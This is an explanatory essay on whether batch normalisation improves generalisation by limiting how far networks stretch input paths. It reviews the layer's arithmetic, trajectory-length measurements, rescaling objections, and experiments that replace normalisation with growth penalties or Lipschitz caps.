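# Batch normalisation as a regulariser: does it work by limiting how far networks stretch their inputs?

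## What batch normalisation does and what there is to explain

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside an artificial neural network, using their mean and spread over a small group of training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up the training of image classifiers. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, described it as the default in most deep learning models. Networks with batch normalisation usually train faster and often make fewer mistakes on new data. Researchers still disagree about why they make fewer mistakes. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, calls this a long-standing open question and offers a new answer.

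Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) gave an earlier, geometric answer in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*. They proposed that batch normalisation helps because it keeps a network from stretching paths through its input space more and more during training.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds an offset to each result (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training goes through the examples in small groups, called batches. After each batch, it changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits the training examples. The learning rate sets the size of the change. Test error is the share of examples not used in training that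 the network gets wrong, and a network with low test error generalises well. A regulariser is anything in training that improves performance on new data other than by fitting the training data better.

### The calculation on one channel

Ioffe and Szegedy place batch normalisation between the matrix multiplication and the nonlinear function. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being one of the layer's output signals. For each channel it takes the mean μ and the variance σ² over the batch, and then replaces every value x by

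y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the values in a channel are the same. Each channel has its own scale γ and shift β, which training adjusts along with the weights. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, starts every γ at 1 and every β at 0.

Suppose a batch has four examples and one channel takes the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10. The deviations are −7, −1, 1 and 7, and their squares average 25, so σ is 5. Leaving out ε, the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the layer's outputs are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8, and a ReLU after it turns the −1.8 into 0.

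Multiplying all four inputs by ten does not change the output, because the mean and the standard deviation also grow tenfold. Multiplying the weights before the layer by any positive factor also leaves the output unchanged, a property called scale invariance.

Normalising alone would limit what the network can compute, since every channel would have mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the task required. The parameters γ and β remove this limit. In the example, γ = 5 and β = 10 restore the original values 3, 9, 11 and 17, so training can undo the normalisation wherever doing so lowers the loss.

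Ioffe and Szegedy also treat μ and σ as part of the network when calculating weight updates. They explain that if a layer adds a bias b and then subtracts the mean, and updates are calculated without accounting for b's effect on the mean, training can keep increasing b to lower the loss. The subtraction cancels each increase, so the loss stays the same and b keeps growing. In their first experiments, models that computed the normalisation outside the training step diverged in this way.

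In image networks, a channel is a map of one filter's responses at every position in the image. Batch normalisation computes each channel's mean and variance over all positions and examples, so a batch of 32 images with 28 by 28 maps gives 25,088 values for each mean and variance.

### During training and afterwards

In training, the output for one example depends on the other examples in its batch. If the fourth value above were 37 instead of 17, the mean would be 15 and σ about 13, and the output for the third example would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4, even though its own value is still 11. Training usually reshuffles the examples on each pass through the data, so the same example produces slightly different outputs each time.

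A trained network should give the same output for an image every time, so after training the layer replaces batch statistics with running statistics, which are averages accumulated during training. With PyTorch's default settings, each new running mean is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current batch mean. The running variance follows the same rule, except that standard implementations first multiply the batch variance by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of examples in the batch (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*). If every batch looked like the one above, the running mean would settle at 10 and the running variance at 33.3 instead of 25, and the value 17 would produce about 3.4 after training instead of the 3.8 it produced during training. The difference is negligible with 64 or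 more values in each channel.

Once μ and σ are constants, the formula reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel:

y = (γ/σ) · x + (β − γμ/σ)

As Qi and colleagues point out, the weights and biases of the preceding layer can absorb both operations. A network of the same shape without batch normalisation could therefore compute the same function as a trained network with it. If batch normalisation improves test accuracy, it does so by leading training to different weights, and explaining the improvement means identifying what is better about the function those weights define.

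### Three effects that need separate evidence

When people say that batch normalisation works, they may mean that it speeds up training, that it makes some networks trainable at all, or that it improves test accuracy among networks that fit their training data equally well. An explanation of one of these effects does not necessarily explain the others.

In the original paper on batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy trained Inception, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach its best accuracy of 72.2%. Adding batch normalisation, with no other change, cut the steps needed to reach that accuracy to 13.3 million, a reduction by a factor of a little over two. The paper's better-known figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from a version that needed only 2.1 million. For that version they also raised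 the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout (a regulariser that switches off random units during training), weakened the penalty on large weights and made several smaller changes. The 14-fold reduction therefore reflects all these changes together with batch normalisation.

Some networks fail to train without batch normalisation. When Ioffe and Szegedy replaced the ReLU in Inception with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, the network without batch normalisation never did better than a random guess among the 1,000 classes, while a version with it reached 69.8%. Depth can also prevent training. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, trained residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its own input through a skip connection, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten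 classes. With batch normalisation, a network of 1,000 layers reached 94.6% test accuracy. Without it, and with nothing to compensate for its absence, a 16-layer network reached 93.0%, but networks of 100 and 1,000 layers did not train at any learning rate tried. We can't learn about regularisation by comparing test accuracy at those depths, because the unnormalised networks learned nothing.

The benefit at equal training fit is the hardest to isolate. Inception's best accuracy rose from 72.2% to 72.7% when Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation and changed nothing else, but they did not match the two networks on training loss, so some or all of the gain may come from a better fit. De and Smith came closer to isolating the benefit by training very deep residual networks without normalisation, starting each block's contribution at zero. These networks reached training losses similar to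 those of the normalised ones. Their test accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.2% against 94.7% with 100 layers and 94.3% against 94.6% with 1,000. On this evidence the regularising effect is real but small, at least for one family of networks on one dataset. De and Smith rank it as the least important benefit of batch normalisation, behind trainable depth and tolerance of large learning rates.

The geometric explanation is mainly meant to account for this regularising effect, so the fact that batch normalisation speeds up training or makes deeper networks trainable does not by itself support it.

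### How to measure stretching

An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a trajectory, as Raghu and colleagues use the word, is a one-dimensional path x(t) through that space, with t running from 0 to 1. It has nothing to do with the path that the weights follow during training. A typical choice is the arc

x(t) = cos(πt/2) · x₀ + sin(πt/2) · x₁

which starts at one image, x₀, ends at another, x₁, and passes through blends of the two. Feeding each point of the arc into the network produces a second path z(t) at any chosen layer. The trajectory length at that layer is the ordinary arc length of this second path:

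ℓ = ∫₀¹ ‖dz/dt‖ dt

In practice one cuts the path into many short pieces and adds up the distances between neighbouring points.

Length distortion is the length of the output path divided by the length of the input path. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) uses this ratio to study networks with random weights and relates it to the input-output Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The network maps a short step of length ds in the unit direction u to a step of length ‖Ju‖ ds. The distortion of a whole path is therefore the average of ‖Ju‖ along it, where u is the path's direction at each point.

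The Lipschitz constant is a worst case. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, f being the function that the network computes. No path can have a length distortion above L, but a particular path may have one far below it.

The map f(x, y) = (2x, y) shows how distortion can differ from the Lipschitz constant. It turns a quarter circle of radius 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has length 1.57, into a quarter of an ellipse with length 2.42, so the distortion is 1.54. The Lipschitz constant is 2, but the map stretches only paths parallel to the first axis by that much, and paths parallel to the second axis keep their length. In a deep network, the gap between the Lipschitz constant and the distortion can become very large. Hanin and colleagues observe that the worst case compounds from layer to layer only if the directions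 one layer stretches most line up with those the next layer stretches most.

Batch statistics complicate these definitions because, during training, the output for an image also depends on the other images in its batch. Than holds the statistics fixed and compares single inputs. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, treat the entire batch as the input and compare pairs of batches. A bound for one kind of comparison need not hold for the other.

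### The stretch factor γ/σ

With fixed statistics, a single normalisation layer changes the length of a path only by multiplying each channel by γ/σ (strictly γ/√(σ² + ε)). Subtracting μ and adding β shift the path without changing its length. The layer shortens a path if σ is larger than γ and lengthens it if σ is smaller.

With γ = 1, a path of length 10 in a single channel leaves the layer with length 2.5 if σ is 4, and length 100 if σ is 0.1. With many channels, each has its own factor, and the path's length is multiplied by a number between the smallest and largest factors, ignoring signs. The largest is the layer's Lipschitz constant. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives this and concludes that capping the Lipschitz constant of a network that uses batch normalisation requires constraining γ too.

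Batch normalisation is therefore not guaranteed to be a contraction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) treats the factor as roughly 1, assuming that γ is close to σ, and warns that gradients may explode when γ is far above σ and vanish when it is far below. But nothing in the layer keeps γ close to σ. γ typically starts at 1 and then changes during training.

There is still reason to expect the layer to limit length, because σ depends on the same signals that the layer rescales, so normalisation cancels any growth that comes purely from larger weights. For example, if training doubles the weights in front of the layer, every path arriving there doubles in length, but σ doubles too, so the length after the layer is unchanged.

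Channels with the same spread can still trace paths of very different lengths. Suppose a channel follows sin(kt) as t runs from 0 to 2π, for some whole number k. Its standard deviation over the path is 0.71 for every k, but the total distance it travels back and forth is 4k. After normalisation with γ = 1, the length is about 5.7 for k = 1 and about 57 for k = 10. The layer removes growth that comes from scale but not growth that comes from folding the path back on itself, and a deep network can fold a path many times. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether real networks with batch normalisation have short trajectories.

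### The proposed explanation and its rivals

Raghu and colleagues write that batch normalisation reduces trajectory length and "hence helps stability and generalization". The thought behind this is that a network which greatly lengthens the path between two images can give very different outputs to inputs that lie close together. A small disturbance, whether in the image or in the weights of an early layer, then grows on its way through the remaining layers. Their explanation comes apart into three claims:

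1. Without batch normalisation, training lengthens trajectories.
2. Batch normalisation prevents this lengthening.
3. The shorter length is the reason why networks with batch normalisation generalise better.

The claims that trajectories lengthen and that batch normalisation prevents this can be checked by measuring trajectories during training in networks with and without the layer. The causal claim needs more evidence, because batch normalisation changes many things at once and shorter trajectories could accompany better generalisation without contributing to it. A fair test would limit trajectory length by some other means and check whether test accuracy still improves. The causal claim would be weaker if networks with batch normalisation generalised better while stretching their inputs at least as much as networks without it.

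Most of the rival accounts concern how training proceeds. Qi and colleagues remark that batch normalisation's effect on the function a network computes is less well understood than its effect on optimisation. Some of the accounts are compatible, since one might explain the training speed and another the test accuracy.

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as earlier layers train. Santurkar and colleagues later found that networks with batch normalisation train about as well when an experimenter adds such shifts back. They argue instead that batch normalisation makes the training loss smoother, so that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argue in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that its main benefit is to permit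 larger learning rates, which speed up training and, through noisier steps, favour solutions that generalise.

According to *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018), the random variation of batch statistics acts as a penalty on γ that weakens as batch size grows. Another account starts from scale invariance. Because the size of the weights no longer affects the output, it instead governs the effective size of each training step, interacting with the learning rate and with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). Amin (2026) analyses this interaction in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* De and Smith focus on the start of training, when batch normalisation shrinks what each residual block adds to its input and so keeps signals and gradients at a workable size through hundreds of layers.

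## The original measurements of trajectory length during training

Raghu and colleagues claim that training lengthens trajectories and that batch normalisation prevents this. They base both claims on plots of a few networks at successive points in training. The plots show real growth in trajectory length in hidden layers, but inferring the network's stability from that growth, and then its accuracy on new images, is much less secure.

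### Growth without batch normalisation

Raghu and colleagues joined two CIFAR-10 images with a circular arc and passed it through a convolutional network. The network had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring positions to shrink the output, came after the second and fifth convolutions. They recorded the arc's length after each layer at nine points in training, from step 0 to step 156,250.

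The initial weights were random with variance σ_w²/k, where k is the number of inputs to a unit. (σ_w is unrelated to the batch standard deviation σ.) σ_w² was set to 2, which gives He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks.

Before training, at step 0, the arc's length did not grow exponentially with depth, that is, by a roughly constant factor at each layer. The authors call this surprising because their theorem on random networks, which Hanin and colleagues later corrected, predicts growth at this setting. After training, the length grew exponentially with depth except at the pooling layers and the last fully connected layer, which has half as many units as the one before it. The plot shows the lengths on a logarithmic axis running from 10 to 100,000.

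Raghu and colleagues attribute the change to growing weights. They separately plotted the scaled weight variance of a CIFAR-10 network's seven layers over about 120,000 steps. It started at 2 and increased in every layer, on an axis that ends at 6. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, if the variance doubled to 4 in every layer and the weights otherwise stayed random, each layer would multiply lengths by an extra √2, and all seven together by about 11. Trained weights are not random, so the true factor could be larger or smaller, but moderate growth in each layer is enough to make lengths rise steeply with depth.

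They also found that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an arc between two digits became longer as training went on. An earlier version of the paper describes what appears to be the same experiment, though it gives the starting σ_w² as 3 and the final text gives 2. The earlier version also reports that an arc between two random points lengthened, but more slowly than the arc between digits. Some of the growth is therefore general, as one would expect from larger weights, and some seems specific to the kind of input the network was learning to classify.

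Whether training lengthens or shortens trajectories depends on the starting weights. In a 2016 survey, the same researchers reported that training shortened trajectories in networks with large initial weights and lengthened them in networks with small ones. In their experiments, trajectories did lengthen at the initialisation most people use. They described training as trading off stability against expressivity, which is the range of functions a network can compute. Changes in both directions also allow a different interpretation from the 2017 paper's, in which training pulls lengths towards a range that suits the task. If so, there may be no runaway growth for batch normalisation to stop.

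### What changed with batch normalisation

For the comparison, Raghu and colleagues trained another convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the same sequence of convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, again starting from σ_w² = 2. They added four normalisation layers, one after the second convolution, one after the fifth and one after each fully connected layer. They plotted the arc's length at steps 0, 395, 7,858 and 156,250.

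At step 0 the normalisation layers divided by variances close to zero, which made them, in the authors' words, "poorly behaved". For example, a variance of 0.0001 makes the stretch factor γ/σ equal to 100 when γ is 1. This passed within a few hundred steps, after which each normalisation layer shortened the path reaching it. The authors conclude that the layers stabilise the representation without sacrificing expressivity.

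This compares the path just before a normalisation layer with the path just after it, within one network. Testing the claim that batch normalisation prevents lengthening would require comparing the arc's length in networks trained with and without it, and Raghu and colleagues don't give those figures. The length axis runs from 100 to 10 million in the plot with batch normalisation and from 10 to 100,000 in the plot without it. The anomalous layers at step 0 may account for the upper end of the first range, so the axes don't show that the normalised network had longer paths, but they give no reason to assume that it had shorter ones.

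The evidence is also limited because each CIFAR-10 plot of a network in training follows a single arc through a single network. For their simulations of random networks, by contrast, the researchers repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. Another pair of images or another random start might give a different result, and the plots don't show how much the results would vary.

The arc passes through inputs unlike anything in the training set. Its midpoint, for example, is 0.71 times the first image plus 0.71 times the second, which looks like a double exposure. Much of the measured length may therefore come from regions of input space that contain no real photographs.

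### The link from length to stability

If small disturbances grow exponentially through the remaining layers, those near the input should grow the most because they pass through the most layers. Raghu and colleagues infer that a trained network should be most sensitive to disturbances in its early weights.

They tested this by training a convolutional network to high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by barely 2 points when added to the fifth. They saw this pattern at many initialisation scales, including σ_w² = 2.

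The very large difference between layers fits the prediction, but it is a difference within one network. To support the explanation of batch normalisation, the experiment would have to show that networks with normalisation layers lose less accuracy under comparable noise, and Raghu and colleagues don't report that comparison. The first layer could also be fragile simply because everything later in the network is computed from its output. If noise destroys the information there, the remaining layers can't recover it, whether or not they stretch their inputs.

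A second experiment in the same paper suggests that early layers can matter more than later ones even without stretching. Raghu and colleagues trained just one layer of a randomly initialised, fully connected network on MNIST and froze the rest. Accuracy on both training and test data was higher the earlier the trained layer came. The networks had k = 100 units per layer, σ_w² = 1 and the hard-tanh nonlinearity, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. The paper's upper bound on the average growth of a short step is σ_w√((k + 1)/k) per layer, which is a factor of 1.005 here, or about 4% growth over eight layers. Raghu and colleagues present the result as evidence for the power of remaining depth, and it may well be, but the frozen random layers hardly stretched typical paths.

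### Rescaling changes hidden length but not the function

A deeper difficulty concerns the quantity being measured. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiply one layer's weights and biases by c, divide the next layer's weights by c, and the two changes cancel:

(W₂/c) · ReLU(cW₁x + cb₁) = (W₂/c) · c · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

The output is the same for every input, but every path in the hidden layer is c times as long. With c = 1,000, a hidden length of 50 becomes 50,000, and the network still makes exactly the same predictions. This also works with pooling layers, because the maximum or average of several values scales with c too. In a network without normalisation layers, choosing a different c for each layer can give the hidden lengths almost any profile, whether rising steeply with depth, staying flat or falling, without changing the network's function.

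Hidden-layer length therefore depends on how the weights represent a function, and two networks that compute the same function can have arbitrarily different hidden-layer lengths. *Luck Matters* (2019), a theoretical study of how ReLU networks train, uses this freedom to simplify its analysis, noting that one can always move the magnitude of a layer's weights into the layer above.

The measured growth is still real. Gradient descent doesn't choose c arbitrarily, and the same network did change between step 0 and step 156,250. The objection matters when comparing networks with and without batch normalisation, because a normalisation layer whose σ exceeds γ in every channel shortens the path whatever the network has learned. The next layer can then undo the shortening with larger weights.

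The drop at each normalisation layer after the first few hundred steps is therefore close to what the formula guarantees. It implies that σ had become larger than γ in the channels that contributed most of the length. This is analysis rather than a finding of the paper, although the authors were aware of a related problem. They left the output layer out of the MNIST plot in the earlier version, citing "artificial scaling of length through normalization". The same caution seems to apply to the hidden normalisation layers.

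Without batch normalisation, the weights grew during training and the trajectories grew with them. So even if the shortening itself is trivial, a layer that makes weight growth harmless may still have changed the course of training. A theorem in *Luck Matters* gives this some support. If a normalisation layer follows a layer of weights, either directly or with only a ReLU in between, the total size of the weights entering each unit stays constant during training, because the gradient is always at right angles to the current weights. (Steps of finite size do increase it slightly, just as the long side of a right-angled triangle is longer than either of the other two.) The paper suggests that this may partly explain why batch normalisation stabilises training, since magnitude can't shift from one layer to its neighbours. But an effect on how the weights evolve doesn't establish that the finished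 network is less sensitive to its inputs.

A more informative measurement would remove the effect of scale, for example by dividing the length of a path at some layer by the straight-line distance between its ends. Multiplying the whole layer by c scales both by the same factor, so the ratio depends only on how much the path bends and folds. Differences in γ/σ between channels would still affect the ratio, so the network's output is the safest place to measure it.

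### Classification requires some growth

Even at the output, a longer path is not necessarily a fault. A classifier has one output per class and converts the outputs into probabilities so that the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between the corresponding outputs. If a trained network gives the first image a 99% probability of being a cat and the second a 99% probability of being a ship, the cat output must exceed the ship output by at least ln 99, or about 4.6, at the first image and fall below it by at least as much at the second. The difference therefore changes by at least 9.2 along the arc, so the output path must have a length of at least 9.2/√2, or about 6.5.

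An untrained network that gives nearly the same outputs for both images has to lengthen the path between them to tell them apart. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that early growth makes the network more expressive and that only large growth makes the representation unstable, but they don't say where useful growth ends.

Training can also keep lengthening the output path after the network has learned to separate the classes. With two classes, doubling both outputs raises the network's confidence in a class from 99% to 99.99%. This lowers the training loss and doubles the path's length, but the network assigns every image to the same class as before, so its test error doesn't change. Raghu and colleagues observed lengthening without batch normalisation in two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. They describe both as reaching high test accuracy, so longer trajectories were at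 least compatible with good generalisation.

### Noise in weights is not noise in inputs

The noise experiment has a related weakness because it changed the weights, while generalisation concerns new inputs to a network whose weights stay fixed. A network's sensitivity to weight changes can differ even when its sensitivity to input changes stays the same. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). Rescaling it with c = 10 leaves the output at 1 when x = 1, and unchanged at every other input. The values in the table are calculated directly.

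| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden path as x goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Change in output when w₁ rises by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Change in output when w₂ rises by 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Change in output when x rises by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the rescaled version, the hidden path is ten times as long, and the output is a tenth as sensitive to noise in the first weight. The stability argument relies on the opposite association. Both versions are equally sensitive to the input.

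Real networks may not behave like this example. A network that greatly amplifies small changes in its early signals will often be sensitive to noise in both its early weights and the image, and the layer-by-layer results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with that. But testing this connection requires perturbing images or computing the input-output Jacobian in networks with and without batch normalisation. Raghu and colleagues instead replaced the normalisation layers with a direct penalty on trajectory length.

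## Experiments that replace batch normalisation with a penalty on growth

If batch normalisation improves test accuracy by limiting how far a network stretches its inputs, penalising stretching directly should bring the same improvement. Raghu and colleagues tried this in a 2017 paper. Other researchers have since penalised the size of a network's signals or capped the sensitivity of its layers, and compared the results with batch normalisation.

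### Trajectory regularisation

Raghu and colleagues took the convolutional network that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and replaced each normalisation layer with a "trajectory regularization layer". At each training step, this layer works as follows:

1. It joins neighbouring examples in the batch with straight lines and measures the length of the resulting path.
2. It divides this length by an original length and multiplies the ratio by λ, a number that training adjusts along with the weights.
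3. It adds the result to the training loss, typically after multiplying it by 0.01.
4. It multiplies all its outgoing signals by λ.

The whole network therefore trains on

classification loss + 0.01 · Σ λᵢ · (current lengthᵢ / original lengthᵢ)

where the sum runs over the regularisation layers. Raghu and colleagues don't define the original length. It could be the length of the same path through the raw images, or the length at that layer when training began.

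The network with trajectory regularisation reached about the same accuracy as the one with batch normalisation, though it took slightly longer to train. Both did considerably better than a network with neither. The published abstract calls the method a simpler alternative with the same performance. It is simpler because the layer behaves the same way during and after training, with no switch from batch to running statistics.

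The comparison covers one architecture on one dataset, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication by late 2026.

### What the penalty acts on

Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that the penalty was responsible, because the layer also contains a learned multiplier. Raghu and colleagues don't report testing either one alone. A change of scale can have a large effect by itself, as it did in De and Smith's unnormalised 1,000-layer networks, whose blocks contributed nothing at the start of training.

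The multiplier also allows training to lower the penalty without shortening the path. Suppose λ is 1 at some layer and the current length is 20 times the original, so the penalty adds 0.2 to the loss. If training reduces λ to 0.1 and multiplies the next layer's weights by 10, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function. The path measured at that layer is as long as before, but the penalty has fallen to 0.02. The penalty always falls when λ does, so its gradient pushes λ down. Raghu and colleagues don't report trajectory lengths for the penalised network, so we can't tell whether its paths were actually shorter.

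The length is also a problem because the regularisation layer receives only the examples in the batch, whereas in their earlier plots Raghu and colleagues followed an arc between two images in fine steps. If training shuffles the examples, as it usually does, neighbours are random pairs, and the average squared distance between random pairs is twice the variance, summed over channels. For example, in the batch 3, 9, 11, 17, the six possible pairs differ by 2, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 14. The squares of these differences average 66.7, twice the variance of 33.3 (calculated with the usual correction for batch size).

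The penalty therefore acts on nearly the same quantity that batch normalisation divides by, and it does not measure any folding between one example and the next. Channels that follow sin(t) and sin(10t) would receive about the same penalty, even though their path lengths are very different. So the experiment is stronger evidence that it helps to control the spread of signals than that it helps to limit the stretching of paths.

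### Penalising spread at every layer

Collins, Ballé and Shlens (2019), in *Accelerating Training of Deep Neural Networks with a Standardization Loss*, tested a penalty on spread without a learned multiplier. They removed batch normalisation and added a term to the loss for each layer:

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

Here μ and σ are the batch mean and standard deviation of each channel. The term is zero when every channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it grows as channels move away from those values. A channel with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 contributes about 47.

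Collins and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for only 1,000 steps. It reached 85.6% accuracy with batch normalisation, 75.2% with the standardisation loss and 24.6% with neither. Most of this difference comes from training speed, since all three versions could pass 98% with more training. To look for a regularising effect, they compared accuracies at equal classification loss and found that the standardisation loss gave no advantage over the plain network. They concluded that most of the gain from the standardisation loss came from faster training.

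On a larger task, classifying three-dimensional shapes, the plain network needed 26,600 steps to reach its best accuracy of 86.5%. With batch normalisation, the network reached that accuracy 4.4 times as fast and went on to 89.3%. With the standardisation loss, it got there 2.2 times as fast. A penalty that holds down growth at every layer recovered a good part of batch normalisation's gain in training speed, but these experiments give little evidence that it regularises.

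### Penalising only the final features

*Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm* (Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides the most informative test of a growth penalty. It separates three effects of batch normalisation: giving the network a better starting scale, standardising the signals at intermediate layers, and limiting the size of the features, the signals entering the final classification layer.

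The limit on feature size comes from γ and β. After normalisation, scaling and shifting, a channel's average square is γ² + β², which comes to 5 in the earlier worked example with γ = 2 and β = 1. Dauphin and Cubuk follow the layer with Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU that in its starting form simply halves its input, which gives

average of ‖features‖² ≈ ¼ (‖γ‖² + ‖β‖²)

Weight decay on γ and β therefore limits the size of the features, however large the signals before the last normalisation layer become. Without that layer, small weights do not guarantee small features, because signals can grow from one layer to the next.

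Dauphin and Cubuk then removed batch normalisation and tried to restore its effects one at a time. They controlled the starting scale with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that signals in a residual network don't explode. They also added one of three penalties: the standardisation loss, the average squared size of the features, or the average squared size of the network's outputs. The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

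| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixup only | 73.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 75.7 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| Fixup and standardisation loss | 74.7 | 95.0 | not reported |
| Fixup and feature penalty | 76.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| Fixup and output penalty | 76.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 |

A penalty at the end of the network recovered the whole benefit of batch normalisation on ImageNet, about 70% of it on SVHN and half on CIFAR-10. The penalty's small lead over batch normalisation on ImageNet may be partly due to tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength in steps of 0.1 and averaged only two runs. The best learning rate was the same with the penalties as with batch normalisation, so a change of learning rate doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

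The training curves fit this account. Networks with and without batch normalisation learned at similar speeds at first. The gap in accuracy opened later, while the features and outputs of the unnormalised networks grew larger. Dauphin and Cubuk had tuned weight decay well, but it did not prevent this growth.

They also trained a ResNet-50, the residual network used for the ImageNet figures, with a single normalisation layer at the final features. With ordinary starting weights, the signals reaching that layer had a norm of about 180,000 before training, but the network still reached 73.8%. With Fixup it reached 74.9%, nearly 70% of the way from the Fixup baseline to full batch normalisation. So most of the benefit in this network doesn't require normalising the earlier layers.

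### Small features and short paths

These results support part of Raghu and colleagues' proposal, that signals grow during training without batch normalisation and that stopping the growth helps. But Dauphin and Cubuk limited the size of the features, whereas a trajectory's length depends on how much the features change along a path. A feature fixed at 50 is large but adds no length, because it never changes. A feature that follows 0.1 · sin(1000t) never exceeds 0.1 in size, but it travels a distance of 400 as t runs from 0 to 2π.

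The two quantities overlap because the average squared size of the features is the squared size of their mean plus their total variance. Limiting it therefore also limits the average distance between the features of random pairs of examples. This makes the feature penalty quite close to what the trajectory regularisation layer computes on a shuffled batch. Neither controls how a path between examples folds.

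Dauphin and Cubuk's output penalty is useful here because rescaling the hidden layers can't change the size of the outputs. They compared networks trained with increasingly strong penalties to batch-normalised ones. Accuracy was much lower when the *outputs* were about as large as with batch normalisation, but comparable when the *features* were. Limiting how far apart the outputs can be is therefore not enough to reproduce batch normalisation's benefit, which is evidence against explaining that benefit by the overall scale of the network's response.

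The penalised networks were also more accurate than the normalised ones on corrupted images. On copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, accuracy was 82.8% both with and without batch normalisation. Since batch normalisation had raised accuracy on clean images, the loss due to corruption grew from 12.1 to 13.3 points. Networks with either the feature or the output penalty scored 84.1% on the corrupted images. If batch normalisation improved accuracy by making networks more stable under disturbances to the image, one would expect it to have helped here too.

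Dauphin and Cubuk took networks trained on ImageNet and switched off a random half of their features. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points for the Fixup baseline, 11.0 for the batch-normalised network and 18.5 for the network with the feature penalty. So even where the penalty matched batch normalisation on clean images, it seems to have produced a rather different network.

### Capping the Lipschitz constant of each layer

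A more direct approach, used by Gouk, Frank and colleagues in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, is to limit how much each layer can stretch any input. After each training step, their method computes the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which for Euclidean length is the matrix's spectral norm. If the factor exceeds a chosen cap, the method scales the whole matrix down so that the factor equals the cap.

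The experiments used VGG networks, which are chains of convolutional and fully connected layers without skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives the percentage test accuracy with the spectral norm capped.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.39 | 56.14 | 96.95 |
| Cap only | 88.98 | 57.51 | 96.59 |
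| Batch normalisation only | 90.45 | 64.17 | 96.90 |
| Both | 93.25 | 70.19 | 98.03 |

The cap is a poor substitute for batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100 it gained 1.4 points where batch normalisation gained 8.0. Together they gained 14.1 points, well over the sum of the separate gains, and on SVHN the combination helped although neither did so alone. In the combined networks Gouk and colleagues capped the normalisation layers too, by limiting γ/σ. (Other researchers have since penalised γ/σ to discourage networks from memorising their training data.)

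The same pattern appears on some of the ten tabular datasets tested with small fully connected networks. On one of these, vowel, batch normalisation raised the plain network's accuracy from 82.3% to 86.2%. A cap based on the largest row sum of each weight matrix lowered it to 76.4% when used alone, but combining the cap with batch normalisation gave 90.9%. In Wide Residual Networks, which already contained batch normalisation, the spectral cap added 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, and made almost no difference on SVHN.

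If batch normalisation worked by keeping worst-case sensitivity low, adding a cap on that sensitivity should have brought little further benefit. Gouk and colleagues' measurements also suggest that batch normalisation did not keep sensitivity low. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with batch normalisation, some layers had Lipschitz constants more than ten times those under other methods, while other layers had constants ten times smaller.

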